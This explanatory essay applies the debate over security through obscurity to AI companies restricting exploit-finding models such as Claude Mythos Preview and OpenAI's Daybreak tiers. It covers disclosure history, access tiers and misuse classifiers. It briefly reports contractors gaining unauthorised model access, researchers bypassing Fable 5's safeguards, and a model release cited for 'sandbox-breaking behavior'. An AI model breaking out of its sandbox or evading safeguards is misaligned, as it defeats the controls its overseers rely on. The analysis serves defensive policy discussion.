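# Security through obscurity and restricted exploit-finding AI models

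## Flaws, exploits and what exactly is kept secret

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of a system's design or weaknesses to keep it safe. Security engineers have long warned against it. Since April 2026 the warning has also been relevant to the decision by some AI companies to let only chosen people use the models that are best at attacking software. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to attack a system. A discovery tool is anything that finds flaws or builds exploits, from a 1990s network scanner to an AI model. A restricted tool is one that only chosen people may use, or use in full.

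On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it had used to find thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical systems, so that they could defend their software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account published on 7 April, reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Anthropic had disclosed that the flaws existed but withheld both the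 list of them and the model from the public.

### The life of a flaw

A flaw starts as a mistake that nobody notices. In 1998 the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, added a feature that lets one computer tell another which pieces of data have arrived. The new code's checks were incomplete, and from then on anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it. Some mistakes are harmless at first. Carlini and colleagues traced one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, to 2003, but it became a flaw only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it.

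Then somebody finds it. The finder may be the maker, an outside researcher or an attacker, and may work by reading the code or by feeding the program millions of odd inputs and watching for a crash. Age and scrutiny guarantee little here. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the mistake, according to Anthropic, and the OpenBSD flaw lasted about 27 years until Mythos Preview found it in a series of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in all. A flaw for which no patch exists, because the software's makers do not yet know of it or have not yet fixed it, is a zero-day. (Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for flaws that the developers did not know about.)

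Knowing about a flaw does not mean being able to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic then sold to the public, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build exploits, more than the ability to find flaws, concerned them most in testing and was a main reason for the restriction.

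There may be a delay between finding a flaw and reporting it. Anthropic passes many of its findings to outside security firms, which reproduce each one before anyone notifies the software's makers. Anthropic acknowledges on its disclosure dashboard (2026) that many flaws that it or its contractors have confirmed remain unreported because of a lack of staff. Until a flaw is reported, the people who could fix it do not know about it.

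People who find flaws usually report them through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the makers privately and publish the flaw only after a set time or a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline exists because makers are slow without one. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' products, said its researchers had let makers set the date for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For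 Serious Bugs* reports the company's explanation that this is partly because a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another.

The makers then write and release a patch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) worked out from OpenBSD's records that its patch was released on 25 March 2026. Releasing a patch also exposes the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Project Zero considers a public change to source code usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even when the makers do not mark it as a security fix.

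From that day the flaw is an N-day, meaning it is public or patched but still present on every system that nobody has updated. Carlini and colleagues think N-days are in some ways the more dangerous kind, and they tested how much work it takes to turn a published flaw into an attack. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

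The last step in fixing a flaw is installing the patch, which is up to whoever runs the machine. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given system, and it can include several delays. For example, a chip maker may repair its driver and send the repair to a phone maker, which must build it into an update before any owner can install it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called the first of these delays the "upstream patch gap" and insisted that a flaw counts as fixed only when the user has installed the update.

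### Four secrets

People who argue about secrecy in security often mean different things by it. At least four things can be secret, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

Suppose a firm sells Cabinet, a server program that offices use to share documents. Before Cabinet opens a document, it should check that the person asking may read it, but a mistake in one line makes it skip the check when the requested document's name is longer than 200 characters. Every document worth stealing has a short name, so a thief gains nothing from the mistake alone. The thief also needs a trick for writing the payroll file's name so that it runs past 200 characters and still leads to the same file.

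The firm keeps Cabinet's source code, and therefore its design, secret. This secrecy is weak because every customer has a copy of the running program, and a patient person can reconstruct something close to the source from it. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview do this with closed-source browsers and operating systems, and it found flaws in the reconstructed code. The firm cannot sensibly change the design once it is out, which is one reason for Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Yet a rival who steals all of Cabinet's source code may read it for a year and never notice the bad line. A flaw in OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years even though anyone could read the code.

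The firm can keep secret both that the flaw exists and where it is. Admitting that Cabinet has a serious flaw would help a thief very little, since everyone assumes that any large program has some. Project Zero relies on this. Since July 2025 it has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while withholding the technical details until the deadline. Willis called such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint". Anthropic at first reveals less. It publishes only a hash, a short string computed from the full report. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but anyone can later use the hash to check the report. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company adds a severity rating once the makers have the report, and the name of the project only when the disclosure period ends.

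Locking away the flaw's location does not stop someone else from finding it. A clerk who pastes a paragraph into Cabinet's file box and sees a document open that should have stayed closed has learned where the flaw is without reading any source code, though the clerk still lacks the padding trick. The firm has no way to notice that its secret is out.

Exploits mostly leak through use. Each attack exposes the method to the victim, whose security staff may record it, and Project Zero notes that complete exploits typically leak when someone detects an attack. An exploit can also spread while the flaw stays obscure. A criminal can buy a finished program and run it against Cabinet to get the payroll file without knowing which line of code is wrong, and the firm may see files disappear for weeks without knowing either. Keeping one exploit hidden also doesn't stop someone else who knows the flaw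 from writing another.

Suppose an AI model can find Cabinet's bad line overnight, and its developer gives the firm access but not the public. Everyone may know that the model exists and what it can do; the developer withholds only its use. This protection fails if someone breaks into an account, someone copies the model, or another developer builds an equally capable one. An intruder with a stolen account knows nothing about Cabinet yet and must still run the model on it and wait, so a developer who notices in time can close the account first.

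According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at outside vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to models beyond their assigned work, and they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would need to run it elsewhere.

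### Which secret the restriction keeps

In April 2026 the design of much of the affected software was public because the software was open source. Anthropic had announced that the flaws existed. Their locations, and the exploits for the unpatched ones, were private under coordinated disclosure, which covers flaws someone has already found and ends on a known date. The restriction on Mythos Preview is a further measure, aimed at everyone who might look for the same flaws or similar ones. In April it had no end date. Anthropic said only that it wanted eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses.

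The public knows that flaws exist, and the flaws are still there, but most people lack the best tools for finding them and turning them into attacks. Even with Opus 4.6, a weaker model that anyone could buy, Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws "almost everywhere we looked". Does holding back the stronger tool protect the machines that still contain the flaws, and if so, for how long?

The Jargon File, a glossary of hackers' slang, defines *security through obscurity* as software vendors' habit of leaving holes unfixed and trusting that nobody will find them. *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) argues that hiding flaws makes repair less likely and attack more likely, though it accepts giving the manufacturer a short early warning. Withholding a tool doesn't fix any flaws by itself, so an office running Cabinet is just as open to the padding trick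 after the developer restricts its model.

The computer scientist Eugene Spafford, who helped to popularise the slogan against security through obscurity, later thought that people had stretched it too far. In *Security Through Obscurity* (CERIAS, 2008), he argued that most systems rely on undiscovered flaws staying undiscovered, and that this works because attackers must spend more effort to find them. He called such protection brittle because it fails once a flaw is known, and he thought the mistake was trying to keep a known flaw secret indefinitely. By that test, restricting access to an exploit-finding model is defensible while makers repair their software, but the slogan applies if the restriction replaces repair.

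Restricting a tool also differs from keeping a flaw secret. A developer can grant access to a tool at different levels and revoke it later. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the three tiers of access that Anthropic has used since October 2026. The location of a flaw is a fact about code that anyone may find, with any tool or none, and no one can take that knowledge back from a person who has it. In this respect a restricted tool is more like a password than a hidden design, because its owner can still limit the damage after a loss.

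But revoking access only stops further searching. An intruder who spent two weeks hunting for flaws with Mythos Preview would keep any they had found after the account closed. Anthropic's list of approved users also doesn't bind anyone else who trains a comparable model. When the company announced the restriction, Logan Graham, head of the frontier red team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, estimated that other companies would release a comparable model in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

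## The argument that secrecy is no defence

The warning against security through obscurity is older than software. Lock-makers argued over it in the 1850s, and writers on ciphers made it a rule of design. Both groups were concerned with whole mechanisms, such as the workings of a lock or the method of a cipher. Security researchers did not widely apply the same reasoning to individual flaws until the 1990s.

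### Locks and ciphers

In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition, an international trade fair, and announced that every lock made in England up to then was easy to pick. Before eleven witnesses, he opened a lock by Chubb, a celebrated English maker, on a vault door in Westminster. It took him 25 minutes, and he locked it again in seven. Bramah, another famous firm, had for years displayed a padlock in its shop window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs opened it after 51 hours of work over 16 days. Bramah paid, but protested that nobody had watched him at work and that no burglar could have screwed his apparatus to an iron door unnoticed.

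The demonstrations started an argument about whether discussing the weaknesses of locks helped thieves. *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which George Dodd compiled and Hobbs corrected, answered that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". On this view, silence kept only honest owners ignorant. The book offered no proof, and a magazine writer of the time complained that Hobbs had taught the method to every lock-picker in England.

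The evidence about how the lockmakers responded is better. According to the same magazine writer, the *Encyclopædia Britannica* had explained how to pick Chubb and Bramah locks nearly twenty years earlier, and very few people had noticed. After Hobbs's public demonstrations, Chubb brought out three improved locks, and Bramah wrote that it had corrected the defects of its padlock.

Hobbs was willing to expose his own lock too. When a locksmith named Garbutt accepted a challenge to pick it, the arbitrators had the lock taken apart in front of him, and Hobbs lent him a similar one to study. Hobbs then rearranged the key's ten movable bits out of Garbutt's sight and used the key to lock the lock. Garbutt knew everything about the lock except that arrangement, and after thirty days he gave it back unopened.

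Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders would use among themselves in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without causing trouble, and the correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they like. The enemy may therefore know the tables, code books and machines, as long as the key stays secret.

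Kerckhoffs worried mainly about how many people would have to keep the secret. If too many officers hold a secret system, any battle one of them fights in may give it away, even if nobody takes a bribe. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary the French army was using. He also rejected an Austrian colonel's new device for scrambling letters, which seemed unbreakable, because it was useless once the enemy had it. He wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

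Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built the idea into the mathematics of ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He assumed that the enemy knows every way the system could transform a message and how likely the sender is to choose each one, but not which one the sender chose, which is the key. Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy must be expected to find out the system eventually. Cryptographers shorten this to "the enemy knows the system", or Shannon's maxim.

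Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the rule to computers in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under their principle of open design, protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, and not on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without compromising it, and sceptical users can check it before trusting it. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the relevant page.

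### The argument in steps

These writers together supply an argument with four premises:

1. Secrets leak. Everyone who has a copy of a design can lose it or sell it. Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes a writer who had heard from a former official at the US National Security Agency that staff there assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.
2. People cannot easily replace a design once they have lost it. Some old British and French locks needed a peculiar way of turning even the right key. The lock-maker John Chubb, in an 1850 paper that the blacksmiths' site anvilfire reproduces, wrote that once someone revealed the trick, "no security remained".
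3. Secrecy hides weaknesses from people who would fix them. Few people outside the payment industry looked at the processors that protect cash-machine PINs during their first 20 years or so. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and others soon found many more.
4. Secrecy weakens the motive to fix anything. A maker whose customers cannot see a weakness loses no sales by leaving it in place.

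This argument leads to the rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrecy works only for a limited time, because secrets leak and what has leaked is hard to replace. It also does damage while the secret holds, because fewer people review the system and there is less motive to fix it.

### Why a key is a better secret than a design

Keys are also secrets, and they can be stolen. Chubb told the Society of Arts in 1851 that the most skilled burglars bribed servants to help them take impressions of locks, from which they made false keys. But an owner who suspects a theft can change the key and keep the rest of the mechanism. Petitcolas (2023) concludes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret is a point where a system can fail, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think that people who quote Kerckhoffs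 often forget the part about replacement. Kerckhoffs warned that an army could not count on changing its keys whenever it wished during a long campaign.

One can also calculate how much protection a key gives. The six movable bits on the smallest of Hobbs's locks can be arranged in 720 different orders. Jeremiah Smith, who had a copy of the key but did not know the order, opened such a lock in just under seven hours by trying one order after another. At one try a minute, trying every order would take about seven years with ten bits and 2.5 million years with fifteen. No such calculation can show how long it will take someone to work out a hidden mechanism.

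Shannon's treatment allows a direct comparison. Suppose the enemy does not know which of three types of cipher an army uses. Shannon counted the choice of type as part of the key, which at most triples the number of possibilities the enemy must consider. One more letter in the keyword of a Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter of the message by an amount that the keyword sets, multiplies them by 26. An army therefore gains more from one extra letter than from hiding which of the three ciphers it uses. (A large number of keys is still no guarantee, because a cipher may have a weakness that lets the enemy skip most of them.)

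Hiding a key doesn't delay any repairs, since a random key contains nothing for a reviewer to correct, and an attacker doesn't get the key by buying the product. Hiding a software flaw's location from the program's makers, however, prevents them from repairing it, and anyone with a copy of the program can look for the flaw.

### From designs to flaws

In *saltzer and schroeder on information protection*, an April 1993 post to the cypherpunks mailing list, peter (1993) wrote that experts dismiss systems that hide cryptographic algorithms or protocols. That claim was about designs. Members of Bugtraq, a mailing list that began later that year, applied it to flaws, which they published in detail, often before a patch existed. This practice became known as full disclosure. They were reacting to makers who failed to act on private reports, and to the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house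 funded by the US government that usually waited for a maker's fix before publishing anything. The same reasoning was extended to tools in 1995 with the release of SATAN, a network scanner.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, wrote in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that his team had long experience of makers who kept quiet about flaws and shipped patches only when forced to, for example by television publicity. A patch could embarrass a company that had promised absolute protection, or a manager who had reassured the board. Anderson also cited an older study of IBM mainframes, which found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it. Google's Project Zero later had a similar experience with makers that set their own deadlines.

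Companies also tried to stop publication. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had described at a trial. The researchers published their attacks in the days before the hearing, and people downloaded the report more than 110,000 times.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who find flaws. It better supports the claim that makers are slow to act without publicity than the claim that publicity makes users safer. Anderson described makers who told customers that published attacks were "not important", and the customers then did nothing. He also noted that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches.

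The security researcher Eric Rescorla took the objection further in 2004, finding that discovering flaws barely reduced the number left to discover. If so, Anderson explained, a patched program is not much harder to attack than before, while an unpatched one becomes trivial to attack as soon as someone publishes the flaw. Finding and disclosing flaws could then do more harm than good. The economists Arora, Telang and Xu concluded in the same year that researchers should disclose sooner or that the law should make software companies more liable for flaws. Secrecy does not protect against an attacker who already knows about a flaw, so it matters a great deal how often a second party finds the same one.

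Coordinated disclosure grew out of this disagreement. It gave companies a private warning first but kept the threat of publication, which the full-disclosure movement had argued was the only thing that made them act. Anderson saw opinion moving towards this approach in the early 2000s and agreed that "without the threat of eventual disclosure, little may get done". He did not think it was a complete solution. One company spent its whole notice period arguing about which department was to blame.

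### When openness helps both sides equally

The older writers assumed that reviewers would do more good with an open design than attackers would do harm. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson tested that assumption with a mathematical model. He proved that, under certain conditions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps or hinders attackers and defenders equally.

He began with a standard account of how testing improves software. Testers find the obvious bugs first and the rarer ones later. If the makers fix each bug as testers find it, after t hours of testing the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly K/t, where K depends on how good the code was at the start. If K is 1, software that has had 10,000 hours of testing will fail about once in the next 10,000 hours.

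Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug ten times harder to find. This slows testing as well as attacks, so the defenders' 10,000 hours of testing find only as many bugs as 1,000 hours of open testing would. An attacker with the source code would then find one of the remaining bugs in about 1,000 hours. Without it, the attacker needs 10,000 hours, exactly as before.

This result holds only if the bugs are independent of one another and numerous enough for statistics to apply, testers find them at random, and makers fix them as soon as anyone finds them. Anderson stressed that real systems break these conditions, and that whether openness or secrecy is better in a particular case depends on how they break them. When someone publishes a new kind of attack, for example, people can quickly check open code for it, while testing a closed program may take much longer, which can protect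 it for a while. Makers also delay patches, customers delay installing them, and hostile testers tend to find more bugs than testers paid by the maker.

He thought it especially important that large numbers of rare bugs favour the attacker. If a program has a million bugs, and each would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who spends a million hours finds about a thousand, and so has only about a one in a thousand chance of having removed the bug the attacker found.

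A restricted tool deliberately breaks the symmetry between attackers and defenders. Anderson did not consider this case, but his formula can be extended to it. Suppose a new tool finds bugs ten times as fast as the old ones, and the software has already had 10,000 hours of testing. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, an attacker's expected wait for a bug falls from 10,000 hours to 1,000. It returns to 10,000 only after defenders have tested for 9,000 hours with the new tool. If they do that testing before attackers get the tool, the wait never falls below 10,000 hours. These are hours of machine time, which can be split across many computers, so in theory a short head start could be enough.

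However, the calculation assumes that makers fix each bug as soon as it is found. In April 2026 they had patched almost none of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so nearly all of those flaws still counted as present in Anderson's formula.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

A common reply is that secrecy can still help as one defence among several. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that some people, especially those used to military security, would have kept a mechanism's design secret even though they agreed it must not depend on attackers' ignorance. Secrecy makes a break-in harder and more likely to be detected. The writer quoted by Citizendium saw nothing wrong with secrecy as an additional hurdle, so long as the designer did not rely on it. He gave the example of the British attack on Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the Second World War. The British were held up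 because they did not know how the machine's keyboard was wired to its rotors.

Even Hobbs and Dodd withheld a method of attack. They wrote that a dexterous thief with access to the open lock might make a false key for a new lock invented by E. B. Denison, but that it was "not advisable to publish" the method.

According to lecture notes from UNSW, an Australian university, obscurity makes a system harder to attack only if the underlying mechanisms are secure, and on its own it gives a false sense of security. Software with thousands of serious unpatched flaws does not meet that condition. If an office keeps a vulnerable server behind a firewall and its staff watch for intruders, restricting the best attack tools adds another layer of protection. But if the server is open to the internet and nobody is watching, the restriction may be most of the protection there is. How much the restriction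 helps then depends on how fast attackers learn by other means, which the legal scholar Peter Swire has modelled.

### What survives when the system is already in use

Kerckhoffs was advising an army on which cipher to adopt. If a system failed his test, the army could choose another. In April 2026, nobody could replace every major operating system and browser. Publishing the whole list of flaws would have told attackers and software makers at the same time, and the makers would still have needed time to write patches and their customers more time to install them. A person can accept that nobody should rely on secrecy and still think immediate publication would have been a mistake.

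Kerckhoffs also distinguished a cipher for a brief exchange among a few people, for which many ingenious methods will do, from one that a whole army uses for an unlimited time. Restricting a model to a few organisations for a short time has something in common with the brief exchange. But Kerckhoffs rejected the claim that military ciphers need to hold for only three or four hours because orders soon lose their value. He answered that some messages stay sensitive much longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve the town, and that an enemy who has solved one message can immediately read every other in the same key. An exploit is similar because it may work against every unpatched machine. Secrecy would therefore have to last until the slowest important users had updated.

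The premise that secrets leak largely applies to restricted models. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview showed that access can spread beyond the intended users, and other developers can build comparable models without a leak. How long this takes is an open question, and it matters because a delay of months may be useful even if a leak is certain in the end.

The objection that a secret is hard to replace once exposed applies only partly to restricted models, because a developer can revoke access to a model but cannot recall a stolen copy.

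The restriction hides weaknesses from some of the people who would fix them, but not all. The makers on Anthropic's list learned from the model of flaws they had missed for years. A volunteer who maintained a small program and had no access gained nothing unless someone else ran the model on that program and reported the results. The old objection applies fully to such volunteers, and it is a strong reason to widen access among defenders.

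It is harder to judge how restricting a model affects software makers' motive to fix flaws. A maker that receives a report under coordinated disclosure works to a deadline, whether or not the public can use the model. But no deadline has started for the many confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported.

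## The argument that restricted access buys time

The companies that restrict exploit-finding models do not expect to keep the capability to themselves for long. They argue that a temporary head start is still worth having, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find once they had equivalent tools.

### Why a delay might be enough

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, describes the worldwide spread of such capabilities as almost certain and the lead of democratic countries as temporary. If both companies are right, withholding a model affects only who gets the capability first.

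Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to the makers of software on which other software depends. A repaired browser protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It reported in May that the first partners had found over ten thousand serious flaws in one month, and that several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla's figure is stronger evidence because it counts repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

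The argument against releasing the model to everyone at once is that attackers could put it to use faster than defenders. Aaron Beardslee, a threat researcher at the security firm Securonix, argued in SC Media's *Why Anthropic was right to form Project Glasswing* that attackers used to be slowed down by the skill, time and broad knowledge needed to break into systems. A model like Mythos supplies part of the skill, so a moderately skilled criminal can get further. Defenders would get the same help, but an attacker can use an exploit immediately, while a software maker has to write, test and distribute a patch that its customers then have to install. By May some volunteer maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

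Unpatched machines are also at risk. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public flaw in the Windows kernel. Finding more flaws does not protect a machine whose owner has not installed an available patch. Restricting access helps that machine only by keeping exploits scarce until the owner installs the patch.

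Anthropic expects exploit-finding models to favour defenders in the long run, because developers will catch mistakes before shipping them. It thinks the danger lies in the interim, when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) calls the interim the "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps with AI before attackers can use them. Its open letter of 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes the same argument. According to TechInformed, more than 150 organisations backed the letter, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several major banks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the message as organisations having only months to prepare. Many of the signatories sell AI models or security services, so the warning also promotes their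 products. But OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months.

The same premise can support giving access to few users or many. OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting a model to a few chosen organisations. Under a policy it called "controlled acceleration", it wanted to equip trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting for more dangerous capabilities. The August letter likewise asks governments to speed up the expansion of trusted-access programmes.

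Some people outside the companies also supported a narrow release. In *Claude Mythos #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called it necessary and said all the alternatives were vastly worse, though he noted that he was not a cybersecurity expert. Simon Willison, who traced the date of the OpenBSD patch, thought the restriction sounded necessary too.

### Four means of restriction

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic chooses who can use the model, and no one else has access. Each organisation must first meet Anthropic's security requirements. Partners then face few limits. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the model's documentation, automated probes monitor their use but do not block requests, because defenders need to do many of the same things as attackers. Price also limits use. Once partners had used up $100 million in free credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens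 (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Trusted-access programmes let people apply instead of waiting for an invitation. OpenAI started one in February 2026, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it announced a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). From June, security vendors could build a trusted-access model into the services they sell, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported, so a customer could benefit without its own account.

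In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). For ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading general model, a separate system screens requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes the screening, which makes it easier to find flaws, review code and investigate break-ins. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and to build exploits better.

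OpenAI tested the difference by measuring how often its models responded to requests for advanced attack work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login, but not whether the responses would have worked. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0%. Red-tier users can therefore get almost everything that OpenAI withholds from Blue users. Applicants for either tier must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their use. Since September, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key.

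Anthropic's counterpart is the Cyber Verification Program. When it opened in the spring, it lifted certain safeguards on Anthropic's public models for security professionals who look for flaws or test their clients' defences, but it did not yet offer Mythos.

Another method is to release the strong model to everyone but block its dangerous uses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic already sold Opus 4.8 to the public, so it gives an attacker nothing new.

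According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find flaws, which a defender might make for good reasons. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A programmer debugging ordinary code may therefore get the weaker model.

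Developers of open-weight models can do little more than delay release, because once the weights are public, anyone can download the model and run or modify it outside the developer's control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no such control after publication. Anthropic's May update said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview each took two weeks on average to patch, so Z.ai's partners had time for only a first round of repairs.

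### How access changed between April and November

Anthropic began in April with about 50 organisations and added about 150 in June, from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. In the 2 June announcement, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public.

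The width of the safety margin may partly explain this apparent reversal. On 2 June Anthropic described the difficulty as making safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's classifiers were strong but imprecise, since they blocked a good deal of legitimate security work. Anthropic still limited the dangerous new hacking ability to vetted users, but it gave the public the rest of the model, including its improved programming ability.

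On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders whom restricted access was meant to help. On 26 June the government approved some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Attackers' other tools kept improving during the suspension, so defenders lost some of their head start.

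Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the arrangement as of November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and the writing of exploits. Organisations can apply for the strongest version, Mythos 5.2, through the Cyber Verification Program. Companies with an enterprise contract can also use it outside that programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor, and the company considers the safeguards just as robust.

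OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak by September. It was more cautious with its next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it at first gave only to selected Daybreak Red customers. It plans to extend access to the whole tier. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level GPT-5.6-Cyber had not reached. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. The two companies disagreed in April about how many defenders to admit, but by November both sold a general model with its hacking abilities blocked and a stronger one to vetted users.

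### Swire's conditions for useful secrecy

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton White House, published *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* in 2004. He began from two slogans. Computer experts hold that there is no security through obscurity, while Americans in the Second World War heard that loose lips sink ships. As Cybersecurity Wiki's summary of the article explains, Swire reconciled them by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers, by alerting them to something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it would help defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem. The answers give four cases:

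| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In Swire's model, secrecy is clearly best only in the military case. Swire ranked the effects as high or low without giving numbers, as the security writer Adam Shostack pointed out in Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Swire wrote about information, such as the location of a flaw or the design of a defence, but his model can be applied to a restricted tool by treating the tool's release as the disclosure.

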